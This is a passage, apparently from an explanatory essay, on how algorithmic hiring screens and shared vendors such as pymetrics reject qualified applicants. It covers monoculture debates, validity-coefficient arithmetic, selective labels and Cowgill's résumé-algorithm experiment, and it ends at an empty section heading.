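Hiring software can score people for jobs they never applied for, which can't be done with a recruiter's past decisions. Bommasani and colleagues picked 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to run them through 495 models. They got results for 939 people, none of whom failed every model. The least successful applicant was recommended by 52 models, or 11%.

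Applying for 495 jobs is unrealistic, so the researchers also simulated a more realistic search that was still wider than applicants' actual ones. For each applicant, they listed every model that had scored anyone who shared a model with that applicant, which raised the average from 1.23 models per person to 145. They then drew models at random from each list. It took 25 draws for the share of applicants without a recommendation to fall below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

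That 0.1% is an average, and some people would do much worse. If the applicant with 52 recommendations applied to models picked at random from all 495, the chance of getting no recommendation would be about 33% after 10 applications and 6% after 25. A recommendation only puts the application in front of a recruiter, so getting an interview would take even more applications.

In Smith's *Q&A* (2026) with the researchers, published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Sarah Bana advises job seekers to apply widely, because more applications through the same system won't produce new evaluations. This advice is hard to follow because applicants seldom know which vendor an employer uses until the test arrives.

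Bommasani and colleagues had data on the recommendations but not on interviews or hires. Some people who weren't recommended for any position they applied for may have quickly found work with an employer that didn't use pymetrics. Bana says the paper contains no causal evidence, so it can't show that sharing a vendor kept anyone out of work for longer.

### Does sharing an algorithm leave more people without work?

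The main philosophical case against monoculture comes from Kathleen Creel, a co-author of the pymetrics study, and the law professor Deborah Hellman. They argue that an employer who interviews only people in purple shoelaces is foolish but doesn't wrong the applicants, because employers don't owe it to applicants to choose efficiently. But if many employers adopt the shoelace rule, someone with plain laces loses access to a large part of the job market, and a loss that big needs a justification. The rule has none if it doesn't help employers, and perhaps not enough even if it does. *Algorithmic Pluralism* summarises the argument as saying that exclusion on this scale is unfair even if overall accuracy is high.

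A model could pass every racial group at the same rate and still reject the same individuals at every employer that uses it, so the argument doesn't depend on group differences.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that critics overlook the number of jobs. In their example, two firms each hire one of three candidates, A, B and C, and Firm 1 chooses first. They assume that nothing is known about the algorithms, so every ranking is equally likely.

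If the firms share a ranking, there are six possible orders. C gets no job in the two that put C last, so the chance is one third.

If each firm has its own ranking, there are 6 × 6 = 36 possible pairs of rankings. C gets no job if Firm 1 hires A and Firm 2 prefers B to C, which happens in six pairs, or if Firm 1 hires B and Firm 2 prefers A to C, which happens in another six. C's chance of getting no job is 12/36, again one third.

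When three people apply for two jobs, one is always left without a job, whether or not the firms share a ranking. Under a shared ranking, Firm 2 can still hire someone Firm 1 rejected, because the runner-up moves to the top once Firm 1 has hired its first choice. If every firm instead hired everyone who scored above 0.5, separate algorithms would put more people in work than a shared one, but only because the firms would be creating more jobs.

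This is a good answer to the claim that monoculture raises unemployment, but a weaker one to Creel and Hellman, who are concerned with what happens to particular people. Suppose one algorithm always ranks C last because C has a tremor. If both firms use it, C never gets a job. If only Firm 1 uses it and Firm 2's ranking is random, C gets a job half the time, though one person still goes without a job in every round.

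Hedden and Raghavan think monoculture is unlikely to leave the same people jobless year after year, because any decent algorithm takes account of things that change, such as recent performance and new qualifications. They also show that separate algorithms can leave out the same person repeatedly, even when every ranking changes. Their first point applies better to software that reads CVs than to pymetrics, whose models score only gameplay. A new qualification would not change an applicant's score, and the stored results stay the same for 330 days.

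They also disagree with Creel about the value of getting through a screen. Creel holds that only people whose applications reach a human have had a chance at the job. Hedden and Raghavan think reaching a recruiter is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job, apart from some encouragement or interview practice. If they are right, the 10% and 4% figures matter only as far as the screening results behind them change who is eventually hired, which the pymetrics records don't cover.

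### When a better algorithm leads to worse hires

Sharing an algorithm may also be bad for employers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm can use its own recruiter or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter. Raghavan later co-wrote the defence of monoculture above.

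Here is an example with invented numbers, using one of their models of ranking errors. Three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to an employer. A recruiter's chance of producing a particular ranking halves with each pair of candidates that the ranking has in the wrong order. For the algorithm, the chance is multiplied by 0.46 instead of 0.5. The algorithm puts the best candidate first 60% of the time and a recruiter 57%. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

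| | Other firm uses its own recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiter | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm gets a better hire by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both use it, their hires average 6.18 in quality, below the 6.21 they would average if both firms kept their recruiters. When the firms share a list, one mistake about the best candidate affects both, and that person goes unhired 12.7% of the time. The figure falls to 11.6% with separate lists, because the second firm may notice a candidate the first one missed. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox in traffic research, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

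The loss is small here, and usually small in the paper's examples. In one it is about 4%, and in another, with three firms and four candidates, the average hire is worth 0.551 instead of 0.552. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the recruiters, sharing it is better for everyone. Under one common model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference.

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a larger market, in which the effect grows with the number of firms. In one simulation, 1,000 applicants compete for 500 jobs at 25 firms. If the firms assess people separately, almost all the jobs go to the strongest applicants, because a strong applicant needs only one good score out of 25. If the firms share one imperfect score, some strong applicants get no job and weaker ones are hired instead. The same number of people end up without a job in both cases.

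Sharing a vendor does benefit the people who are hired. An applicant who gets an offer from one firm gets offers from all of them, so everyone who finds a job gets their first choice. Sending many applications also gives less of an advantage, which is fairer to people who can send only a few.

These results assume that separate assessors make unrelated mistakes. Hedden and Raghavan doubt this, since hiring managers share prejudices about accents and looks, and vendors train their models on overlapping data. Overlapping mistakes reduce what employers gain by assessing people separately. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, a single algorithm that averaged the scores of many others did better than using those algorithms separately, though they admit that building it may not be practical. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds a limit on the total loss when firms choose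 their own methods, and concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave. All of this work is theoretical, and nobody has yet compared the quality of hires in a real industry before and after its employers moved to one vendor.

### Adding chance to the screen

Creel and Hellman want to keep employers from all making the same mistake. They don't propose finding each model's mistakes, because a vendor can't tell which applicants its model has misjudged. Several models can be equally accurate overall but wrong about different people. In Creel and Hellman's example, ten out of 1,000 applicants are qualified. One model identifies all of them except Juan, and another identifies all except Alice.

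If every employer uses the model that misses Juan, they all reject him. If the software picks one of the two models at random for each application, he has an even chance of passing each time, and the chance that four employers all reject him is 1 in 16. Employers do just as well with random selection, because either model finds nine of the ten.

This would work less well at a vendor that stores results, because picking a different model changes how much weight a bad session gets but doesn't remove it. Letting rejected applicants play the games again would address the problem more directly.

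*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024), which Creel co-wrote, argues for randomization on grounds of fairness. It draws on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that when several people have a claim to something they can't share, each should have a chance of getting it. Hedden and Raghavan answer that job applicants don't have equal claims, because some would do the job better. They add that even if applicants' chances should match their merit, a deterministic choice can come closer to that than a lottery. If two candidates deserve chances of 90% and 10%, hiring the stronger one outright gives them 100% and 0%, which is closer than the 50% each would get from a coin toss.

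Hiring scores rarely separate people that well. In the invented pool of 100 applicants, with a validity of 0.3, about 63% of the people the screen recommended would perform well, and so would 42% of those it rejected. Two applicants just above and just below the cutoff would differ even less, so choosing between them by coin toss would be closer to what they deserve than always passing one and rejecting the other.

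Bana suggests a simpler approach, in which employers regularly let a random selection of applicants through the screen and see how they do. At an average pymetrics position, letting through 5% of the rejected applicants would add about 50 applications to read. A few applicants whom the vendor's models keep rejecting would reach a recruiter, and the employer would begin to learn how well the people it normally turns away would do.

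## How many good candidates a score rejects

In the invented pool of 100 applicants, hiring by a score with a validity of 0.3 meant rejecting 25 of the 50 people who would have done the job well. The equivalent figure for other validity coefficients and cutoffs can be calculated geometrically if score and performance are jointly normal. Jointly normal means that each follows a bell curve, and that performance among people with the same score also follows a bell curve, with a higher average at higher scores.

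### When half of the applicants pass

Suppose that the top half of applicants by score pass, and that a good worker is anyone who would perform above the median. The share of good workers whom the screen rejects is then

share rejected = 1/2 − arcsin(r)/π

where r is the validity coefficient and arcsin(r) is the angle whose sine is r. To see why, plot each applicant as a dot, with score running across and performance running up. If r is 0, the dots form a round cloud, and the two median lines cut it into equal quarters. A positive correlation stretches the cloud along the diagonal. Squeezing it back into a circle tilts the lines, so the wedge of people above both medians opens from 90 degrees to 90 + arcsin(r). At an r of 0.3, the wedge is 107.5 degrees, or 29.8% of the circle. Good workers make up half of the applicants, so about 60% of them pass and 40% don't.

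| Validity | Roughly the estimate for | Good workers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Drawing names from a hat | 50% |
| 0.2 | Conscientiousness questionnaires; ability tests in this century's studies | 44% |
| 0.3 | Ability tests, on the revised estimate | 40% |
| 0.5 | Ability tests, on the old estimate | 33% |

A score with a validity of 0.3 therefore prevents only about a fifth of the wrongful rejections that a lottery would cause. Rejecting just one good worker in ten would require a validity of 0.95, which no hiring method comes close to.

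### When one applicant in ten passes

Employers with thousands of applicants set the cutoff much higher. One person's chance of passing is

chance of passing = Φ((r × y − c) / √(1 − r²))

where y is how well the person would perform and c is the cutoff, both in standard deviations from the average. If 10% of applicants pass, c is 1.28. Someone at the 99th percentile of performance has a y of 2.33, so with a validity of 0.3 the chance is Φ(−0.61), or 27%.

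| Performance percentile | Chance of passing at r = 0.3 | Chance of passing at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 99th | 27% | 45% |
| 90th | 17% | 23% |
| 50th | 9% | 7% |
| 10th | 4% | 1% |

A candidate at the 99th percentile is nearly three times as likely to pass as under random selection, but still fails almost three times out of four.

The same screen works well for the employer. If 1,000 people apply and 100 pass, selecting by score would pick 22 of the 100 best performers, while a lottery would pick 10. Those who pass would perform 0.53 standard deviations better, on average, than the typical applicant. A vendor can accurately claim that the test more than doubles the number of top performers hired, even though it rejects 78% of them.

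With only 100 places, even a perfect test would reject 400 of the 500 applicants who would perform above the median. The score rejects 429, and a lottery would reject 450. So the score's errors account for only 29 of the 429 rejections, and the shortage of places accounts for the other 400. Rejected applicants can't tell which of the two kept them out.

### Why a weak test can still pay

Taylor and Russell (1939), in *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests*, thought that employers were too pessimistic about ordinary validity coefficients. The usual yardstick at the time was 1 − √(1 − r²), which makes a test with a validity of 0.5 only 13% as good as a perfect one, and a test with a validity of 0.2 only 2% as good. Taylor and Russell, who worked for the Western Electric Company, proposed asking what share of the people hired would turn out to be satisfactory.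 Their tables give the answer for any combination of the test's validity, the selection rate and the share of present employees who are satisfactory. These are some of their figures for an employer with half of its staff satisfactory:

| Validity | 90% of applicants hired | 50% hired | 10% hired | 5% hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 52% | 56% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 52% | 60% | 71% | 74% |
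| 0.5 | 54% | 67% | 84% | 88% |

An employer that has to hire nearly every applicant gains almost nothing from any of these tests. One that can hire the top 5% gains more from a test with a validity of 0.2 than an employer hiring half of its applicants gains from a test with a validity of 0.3. In Taylor and Russell's comparison, a test with a validity of 0.5 is more useful to an employer hiring 20% of applicants than a perfect test is to one hiring 65%.

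A later set of tables, which O'Reilly's *The Naylor-Shine Table for Determining the Increase in Mean Criterion Score* reproduces, gives the average improvement in performance instead:

average gain = r × (height of the bell curve at the cutoff / selection rate)

With a validity of 0.2 and 10% hired, the average hire performs 0.2 × (0.1755 / 0.10), or 0.35, standard deviations better than a random one. If a standard deviation of performance is worth £8,000 a year, an invented figure, each hire is worth an average of £2,800 a year more. Testing ten applicants per place at £20 each costs £200. An employer with a large pool can therefore profit from a test that is wrong about most individuals, and Sackett and colleagues make a similar case for keeping ability tests in high-volume screening.

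The gain from hiring by score is directly proportional to the score's validity, according to Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 review, *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods*, so a lower validity estimate means a smaller gain. Hunter (1984) valued ability-based hiring for entry-level US federal jobs at $15.61 billion a year, using a validity of 0.53. The same method would give about $9.1 billion at 0.31 and $6.5 billion at 0.22. Hunter also calculated that replacing ranking by score with a low cutoff would lose 83% of the value. An employer that uses a low cutoff to reject fewer good people at the first screen therefore gives up most of the score's value, unless it has a better way of choosing among those who pass.

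Taylor and Russell's tables answer only the employer's question. They show what share of the people hired are good, which *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension* identifies with the "positive predictive value" of a medical test. Doctors also want to know a test's sensitivity, meaning the share of ill people it detects. The equivalent in hiring is the share of good workers who pass, and the tables give it with one more step:

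share of good workers who pass = table entry × selection rate / share who are satisfactory

For a validity of 0.3 with 10% hired, this is 0.71 × 0.10 / 0.50, or 14%.

Taylor and Russell also assume that applicants resemble the present employees. If the employer already chooses its staff with some success, a smaller share of applicants than of employees will be satisfactory, and the table will overstate the proportion of new hires who succeed.

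Allred (1991), in *Alternatives to the Validity Coefficient for Reporting the Test-Criterion Relationship*, recommends a chart of the success rate at each score level. In a made-up set of 1,000 people, with a test validity of 0.19, 67% of those in the top score band succeeded, as did 41% of those in the bottom band. With a validity of 0.52, the figures were 79% and 14%. The chart for the weaker test would show an employer that about two in five of the lowest scorers could do the job, which is not obvious from the coefficient alone.

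### Why employers don't see these errors

Employers can rate only the people they hire. The employer with 1,000 applicants eventually learns that 71 of its 100 hires work well, but not that 429 of the applicants it rejected would have done so too.

Even the 71% is ambiguous, because choosing at random would produce the same result if 71% of all applicants could do the job well. The employer can't tell whether the test helped or the job was easy without knowing how the rejected applicants would have done.

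Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A label is the outcome that a model learns to predict, and here only the people hired have one. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) gives the example of a manager who feels threatened by very competent women and hires women only if they interviewed badly. The interview results are not in the data, so the model learns only that the women hired did worse in the job than the men, and it wrongly gives female applicants lower scores.

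Prejudice in past hiring can also make a model overrate the group that faced it. *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) describes a manager who demands higher expected productivity from Black applicants than from white ones. The few Black applicants who meet this higher standard are better workers than white colleagues with the same recorded qualifications, so a model trained on these hires overestimates Black applicants in general. Which group a model underrates therefore depends both on how past hiring was biased and on what the manager saw that the data left out.

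Retraining a model on new hires tends to correct its overestimates but can leave its underestimates in place indefinitely. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), which lists job admissions among its applications, studies a cycle in which a model scores people and is then retrained on outcomes from only those above the cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is a 50% chance of doing well, and a model gives former soldiers 60% and people returning from a long illness 40%, when the truth is the reverse. The employer hires soldiers, sees 40% succeed, and the next version corrects the estimate. It hires nobody from the other group, so that estimate stays at 40%.

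*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains when statistics can estimate how rejected applicants would have performed. An exact estimate requires that the records contain everything relevant to both selection and outcome, and that every kind of applicant had some chance of selection. If the person choosing saw something relevant that the records lack, statistics can give only a range. A fixed cutoff breaks the second condition, because applicants who score below it have no chance of selection.

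### Ways to learn about the people rejected

In the cleanest design, which Allred describes, the employer tests everyone and then hires without regard to the scores. The US Employment Service came close in the studies where it tested applicants and kept the scores from employers. But if the employer would otherwise hire the top-scoring tenth of applicants on a test with a validity of 0.3, it gives up an average of 0.53 standard deviations of performance in that group of recruits.

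Hiring a random selection of people from just below the cutoff sacrifices much less performance, since they should be almost as good as those just above it. But because the two groups are so similar, an employer would have to hire a very large number of them to learn anything about the test. At a validity of 0.3 and a cutoff at the median, the tenth of applicants scoring just above the cutoff would outperform the tenth just below it by only 0.08 standard deviations on average. Detecting that difference takes about 2,700 hires from each group. Comparing the lowest-scoring tenth with the highest takes about 15 from each, because the expected gap is more than one standard deviation. A small employer that wants to know whether its test works would learn more by hiring a few people with very low scores, if it can bear the risk.

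Researchers can sometimes estimate how many good candidates are rejected without hiring anyone extra, by comparing strict and lenient screeners. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied applications for consulting, finance and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 company, which assigned each application at random to a résumé screener, so every screener saw the same mix of people. Suppose that a strict screener interviews 50 of 1,000 applicants and the company hires 5, while a lenient one interviews 100 of another 1,000 and the company hires 10. The lenient screener's extra 50 interviews led to 5 hires, the same 10% rate as the strict screener's picks. The strict screener must therefore have rejected many people who were as good as those interviewed.

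In the real data, too, applicants who got past strict screeners did no better than those who got past lenient ones. Screeners at this company seem to have spotted little that the résumés didn't already show. But Li and colleagues mostly measured whether the company hired the applicant, and had job ratings for only a small subset. A good applicant whom the interviewers also misjudged would count as a correct rejection.

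Comparing screeners works less well for automated scores, because software applies the same cutoff to everyone. Comparing employers that use the same test with different cutoffs might be a substitute, but applicants choose where to apply, so they are not randomly assigned to a cutoff.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes other ways to use disagreement between decision-makers, mostly from research on judges. One method treats a case as a failure if several decision-makers consistently rejected it. That would be a bad assumption in hiring when the rejections came from a single vendor's models, because the software's repeated rejections would be used as evidence that it was right to reject the candidate.

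Li and colleagues also tested an algorithm that, when two applicants have the same predicted chance of success, selects the one whose prediction is less certain and learns from the result. They estimate that the company would have hired 27% of the applicants this algorithm chose for interview, compared with 32% for a conventional model and 10% for the human screeners. For applicants who were never interviewed, they inferred results from similar applicants who were. If these estimates are roughly right, selecting less certain applicants lowers the hiring rate by a few percentage points compared with the conventional model, but the rate is still far higher than the screeners'.

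### If a few people do most of the work

All the calculations so far assume that performance follows a bell curve. *The Best and the Rest* (2012) argued that it usually doesn't. O'Boyle and Aguinis collected 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and a power law fitted better in 94% of the samples. Under a power law, most people are below average and a few are far above it. A bell curve predicts that about 35 of the 25,006 agricultural researchers would have ten or more papers in the top journals, but 460 did. Across all the academic fields, the top 1% of researchers produced 10% of the papers and the top 5% produced 26%.

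*On the Distribution of Job Performance*, a 2014 reply by Beck, Beatty and Sackett, attributes the departure from a bell curve to the measures used. For example, the sample of researchers included only people who had published in a leading journal. The reply lists seven conditions for a fair test, including that measures cover the full range of performers, a fixed period and comparable jobs. A bell curve fitted better when measures came closer to meeting these conditions.

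Joo, Aguinis and Bradley later took a middle position in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*. They tested seven types of curve on 229 samples, including bank tellers, call-centre staff and grocery checkers. The best fit for 75% of the samples was a curve with a long tail that thins out faster than a power law's. They count results, such as sales, whereas Beck and colleagues define performance as behaviour, so the two sides are partly measuring different things.

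Supervisors' ratings can't settle whether performance follows a bell curve. O'Boyle and Aguinis left them out because employers often tell raters to follow one. Marritt's *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the one you think* uses a simulated company to show that random error in ratings can also produce a bell curve. After five years of hiring, resignations and dismissals, the workers' real abilities no longer followed a bell curve, but their ratings still appeared to.

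A skewed distribution of performance changes how much output is lost with each error, but not necessarily the number of errors. The table compares two jobs in which 10% of applicants pass a screen with a validity of 0.3. In the bell-curve job, the standard deviation of output is 25% of the average. In the skewed job, the top 1% produce 10% of total output, as in the research data. Both calculations assume the same relationship between score and performance rank.

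| | Bell-curve job | Skewed job |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of performers whom the screen rejects | 69% | 69% |
| Extra output per hire, compared with a lottery | 13% | 66% |
| Share of the pool's potential output lost with the rejected top 1% | 1% | 7% |

When a few top performers produce much of the output, an employer gains far more from screening applicants but also loses far more when the screen rejects a top performer. *HRM's financial value from obtaining more star performers* (Joo, Aguinis and colleagues, 2022) used actual output data and estimated the value of better selection at up to nine times the figure from methods that play down top performers.

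These estimates depend on the score predicting who will perform exceptionally. In *How much does performance differ between people*, a literature review, Daniel and Todd distinguish how unequal performance turns out to be from how unequal anyone could have predicted it to be. A bestselling author may owe much to luck and marketing, which no test could measure in advance. They found that several predictors still seem to work among top performers, but that the known correlations are consistent with predicted performance following either a bell curve or a skewed one. Most validity coefficients also come from supervisors' ratings, so a score with a validity of 0.3 for ratings may predict exceptional output better or worse than the table assumes.

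## Unconventional candidates: who is screened out and who is let in

Hiring scores reject some kinds of good workers more often than others. An unconventional candidate is an applicant whose career, education or traits differ from those of the people an employer usually hires, such as a chef who applies for a programming job or a salesperson who scores very low on extraversion. A score can count against such people for reasons unrelated to their work. The model may favor applicants who resemble current staff, the employer may have set an ideal profile that they don't fit, or the data may include too few similar people for a confident prediction.

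### Likeness to current staff

A model like those of pymetrics compares an employer's staff with random players, so an unusual habit lowers an applicant's score only if it is rarer among the staff than among the players. It may be rarer because the employer has seldom hired people with that habit.

Small differences add up, though. Suppose that an applicant has three unrelated habits, each 30% less common among the staff than among the random players. In the simplest kind of model, one such habit alone would give a score of 0.7 / (0.7 + 1), or 0.41. For all three, the software multiplies the ratios:

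0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34, and 0.34 / (0.34 + 1) = 0.26

The applicant fails clearly without being very different from the staff in any single way.

The small number of examples makes this worse. If a type of person does the job as well as anyone but makes up 2% of the workforce, a sample of 50 staff will include nobody of that type 36% of the time, even if the employer has always hired fairly. The model then has no example of such a person doing the job. If the vendor later retrains it on people it recommended, the type is likely to become even rarer.

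### Distance from an ideal profile

Some employers score applicants by their distance from a target for each trait. If the target is the average of the best staff, it may describe none of them. Suppose half of a firm's best salespeople score 90 on extraversion and win customers by talking, while the other half score 30 and win them by listening. The average is 60, so an applicant who resembles either half is 30 points off target, while one who scores 60 gets a perfect result despite resembling none of the best salespeople.

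The distance formula also heavily penalizes people with one extreme trait, because it squares each gap. Someone who is 30 points off target on one trait and on target for the other four has a distance of 30. Someone who is 12 points off on all five has a distance of √(5 × 12²), or about 27, and ranks higher, even though their gaps total 60 points.

An ideal profile makes sense only if people who score either above or below the target do worse work. The research on curved relationships between scores and performance did not find this for conscientiousness.

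### Equal predictions, unequal certainty

Nora and Sam apply for the same job, and a model estimates that each has a 50% chance of doing well. Nora has the usual degree and comes from a competitor. The firm has hired hundreds of people like her, and about half did well. Sam is a chef who learned to program at night. The firm has hired almost nobody like him, so his 50% is little more than a guess. For simplicity, suppose that people like Sam do well either 70% or 30% of the time, and that the two rates are equally likely.

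If the firm has one vacancy, it has no reason to prefer either of them. But suppose it has 100 such jobs to fill over the next few years. If it hires only people like Nora, about 50 will do well. If it instead gives the first ten jobs to people like Sam, on average five of those will do well, as many as if it had hired ten people like Nora, and the firm will have learned something about how well people like Sam do. If six or more of the ten succeed, it keeps hiring people like Sam. Otherwise it hires people like Nora. The remaining 90 hires then succeed 58% of the time on average, and about 57 of the 100 do well.

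The firm can stop hiring people like Sam if the first ten turn out badly, so it risks a small loss on those ten for a possible benefit on all the rest. This gains almost nothing for a small company that hires one programmer every few years, or for a firm that keeps no record of how its recruits perform.

A model that ranks applicants only by predicted performance would treat Nora and Sam as a tie. In a large pool, people like Sam usually do worse than that, because a well-built model pulls uncertain predictions towards the average:

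predicted performance = validity × score

Suppose that conventional and unconventional applicants are equally good workers on average, but that the score has a validity of 0.3 for the conventional group and 0.2 for the unconventional group, on which the employer has less data. Performance and scores are both measured in standard deviations from the average. If the top 10% of conventional applicants pass, the cutoff is a predicted performance of 0.3 × 1.28, or 0.384. An unconventional applicant needs a score of 0.384 / 0.2, or 1.92, to reach the same cutoff, and only 2.7% do.

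When half of conventional applicants pass a cutoff, half of unconventional applicants do too. When 90% of conventional applicants pass, an even larger share of unconventional applicants do, because few of them have very high or very low predictions. Uncertainty therefore hurts unconventional applicants most when an employer takes only the top few from a long list.

### What employers say about the people they miss

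Much of the evidence that employers lose good people in this way comes from surveys. Fuller, Raman and colleagues surveyed more than 2,250 executives and more than 8,000 "hidden workers" in the United States, Britain and Germany for *Hidden Workers* (Harvard Business School and Accenture, September 2021). Hidden workers are people who want a job, or more hours, but whom companies' hiring processes overlook. They include carers, veterans, refugees, former prisoners and people without the usual qualifications. The report estimates that the United States has more than 27 million of them.

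Among employers that used recruitment software, 88% thought their hiring process turned away qualified candidates for high-skilled jobs because those candidates did not match the exact criteria in the job description, and 94% thought so for middle-skilled jobs. These figures include employers who thought it happened only sometimes, so they do not show how many qualified candidates were lost. They are also opinions, since employers do not see how the people they turned away would have performed.

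The survey is largely about résumé filters. Almost half of the companies automatically rejected people with a gap of more than six months in their work history, whatever the reason. Fuller and colleagues mention gaps caused by difficult pregnancies, a spouse's illness and military families having to move. Hidden workers who described themselves as long-term unemployed had, on average, applied for 44 jobs in five years and received 1.2 offers. Asked which criteria kept them out of work, 36% of hidden workers chose years of experience and only 13% chose assessments such as maths or psychometric tests.

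A trait score could help some of these people. A reasoning test does not take account of a five-year career break, so a carer returning to work might pass the test but fail the résumé filter. The survey supports the claim that rigid criteria screen out good applicants, but it provides little evidence on whether personality or ability scores do the same.

Employers who had hired hidden workers said these recruits did better than their colleagues on six measures, including productivity and attendance. But those employers had chosen which hidden workers to hire, and companies that had bad experiences would probably have stopped hiring them.

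### The Nobel laureates who failed an IQ test

The best-known story about a test that missed talent comes from a study of gifted children, not from hiring. In 1921 Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford University, began a lifelong study of about 1,500 gifted children in California, most of them chosen for an IQ of at least 135 or 140. None of the children he selected won a Nobel Prize, but two schoolboys who took the test and scored too low later did. William Shockley shared the 1956 physics prize for work on the transistor, and Luis Alvarez won the 1968 physics prize for work on subatomic particles.

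This proves that a person below a high cutoff can do extraordinary work. Critics often take it to prove that the test was useless as well, which does not follow, because far more children fell below the cutoff than above it. Suppose, with round invented numbers, that 1,500 children passed and 148,500 did not, and that two of the 150,000 later became laureates. Also suppose that a child who passed was 20 times as likely to become a laureate as one who did not. The chance that any particular laureate had passed is then

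(1,500 × 20) / (1,500 × 20 + 148,500) = 17%

and the chance that both had failed is 0.83 × 0.83, or 69%. Even if passing made a child 100 times as likely to win, both laureates would come from the larger group a quarter of the time. Two cases can't distinguish a useless test from a very good one.

Shockley and Alvarez also lost very little, because Terman's cutoff only kept them out of a study. Both went on to leading universities, which judged them on other evidence. But a hiring cutoff can stop anyone from looking at the other evidence, especially when many employers use the same one.

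### Early stars and later ones

*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on top scientists, musicians, athletes and chess players. It finds that exceptional young performers and world-class adults are largely different people. According to The Common Reader's *High performers are late bloomers*, the review covers 19 datasets with 34,839 top adult performers, and among the very best, those who reached higher peaks tended to have performed less well early on. *Is talented youth nurtured the wrong way?*, a press release from Güllich's university, RPTU, says that world-class performers had practised more disciplines than those just below them and had improved more gradually when young.

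These results suggest that an employer looking for future stars should not rely on early distinction. Early performance may still help predict adult performance, even though the top performers at the two ages are mostly different people. Suppose that early and adult performance have a correlation of 0.5, which is higher than almost any hiring score achieves, and that both follow a bell curve. Only about 13% of the top 1% of young performers would then be in the top 1% as adults, but that is 13 times as many as chance would produce.

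The negative link among the very best has a similar explanation, at least in part. Anyone who reached the top after a weak start must have had some other advantage, such as faster improvement later. Comparing only people who reached the top can therefore make a good start look like a handicap, even if it helps in the population as a whole. An employer filling an ordinary job is also trying to predict how someone will work over the next year or two, rather than whether they will eventually reach the top.

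### An algorithm that let unusual engineers in

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) provides the strongest evidence that algorithms don't always favour conventional people. A large company hiring software engineers in one location trained an algorithm on the résumés of several hundred thousand earlier applicants to predict who would get an offer. The algorithm then scored about 40,000 new applicants and selected the roughly 800 with at least a 10% chance of an offer.

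A virtual coin toss decided whether each of the 800 candidates got an interview automatically or went through the company's usual screening. The experienced screeners did not know about the algorithm, and the interviewers did not know which route each candidate had taken.

The screeners would have interviewed about half of the 800 anyway, and about a fifth withdrew. The automatic interviews added the remaining 30%, people whom the algorithm approved and the screeners would have rejected, most often for a lack of qualifications. The experiment measures how well these extra people did by comparing the two halves:

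pass rate of the extra people = difference in offers / difference in interviews

With 400 people in each half, the automatic interviews would add about 120. About 37% of the extra people passed, which would be about 44 in this example. They were 14% more likely to pass than applicants whom both the algorithm and the screeners approved. They accepted 87% of the offers they received, and were less likely to mention a competing offer in salary negotiations. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by the lines of code they added or deleted. This measure is crude, though colleagues reviewed every contribution and the company did not reward people for writing more lines.

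Cowgill reports that the gains came from non-traditional candidates, including people from less prestigious colleges and people with no referral or previous experience. The algorithm also raised the number of women and racial minorities hired. Interviewers rated its picks higher on leadership and cultural fit, but no higher on general aptitude.

There is less evidence for the finding about non-traditional candidates than for the other findings. The 2020 draft states it in the abstract and introduction, but the section meant to break down the results by type of candidate is blank. Cowgill's online CV (2026) does not list the paper as published or under review.

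The design also limits what the experiment can show about rejection. The algorithm could only grant interviews, and applicants it scored low still went to the human screeners, whereas some employers use software to reject everyone below a cutoff. The company also made an offer to everyone who passed, so an extra recruit did not take someone else's place. And this algorithm read résumés, so its success is not direct evidence about trait scores.

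### Why copying past decisions can work, or fail

An algorithm trained on a company's past choices can find people whom the company's screeners reject. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019) attributes this to the inconsistency of human judgement. Recruiters who prefer conventional applicants still choose an unusual one now and then, perhaps because they are in a good mood, and the algorithm learns from how these accidental experiments turn out.

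In the model, a recruiter repeatedly chooses between a conventional and an unconventional candidate. The company records only whether each person got an offer, so someone whom the recruiter passed over counts as a failure. The algorithm therefore learns this figure for each type:

recorded success = how often the recruiter chooses the type × how often those chosen pass

Suppose that unconventional candidates pass 60% of their interviews and conventional ones pass 30%.

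| Recruiter chooses the unconventional candidate | Recorded success, unconventional | Recorded success, conventional | Algorithm chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 6% | 27% | Conventional |
| 30% of the time | 18% | 21% | Conventional |
| 40% of the time | 24% | 18% | Unconventional |

At 40%, the algorithm always picks the better candidate, whom the recruiter picked less than half of the time. At 10% or 30%, unconventional candidates, who used to get some interviews, get none. The turning point in this example is one choice in three. The bigger the real difference in quality, the less inconsistent the recruiter has to be for the algorithm to pick the better candidate.

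This explains how one algorithm can help unusual applicants and another can exclude them. It also gives a reason to worry about fixed cutoffs. Software applies a cutoff the same way every time, so the accidental experiments that come from human moods stop. Cowgill makes this point about algorithms in general, and notes that deliberate experiments would be a more efficient way to learn than accidental ones.

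### Choosing people the model is unsure about

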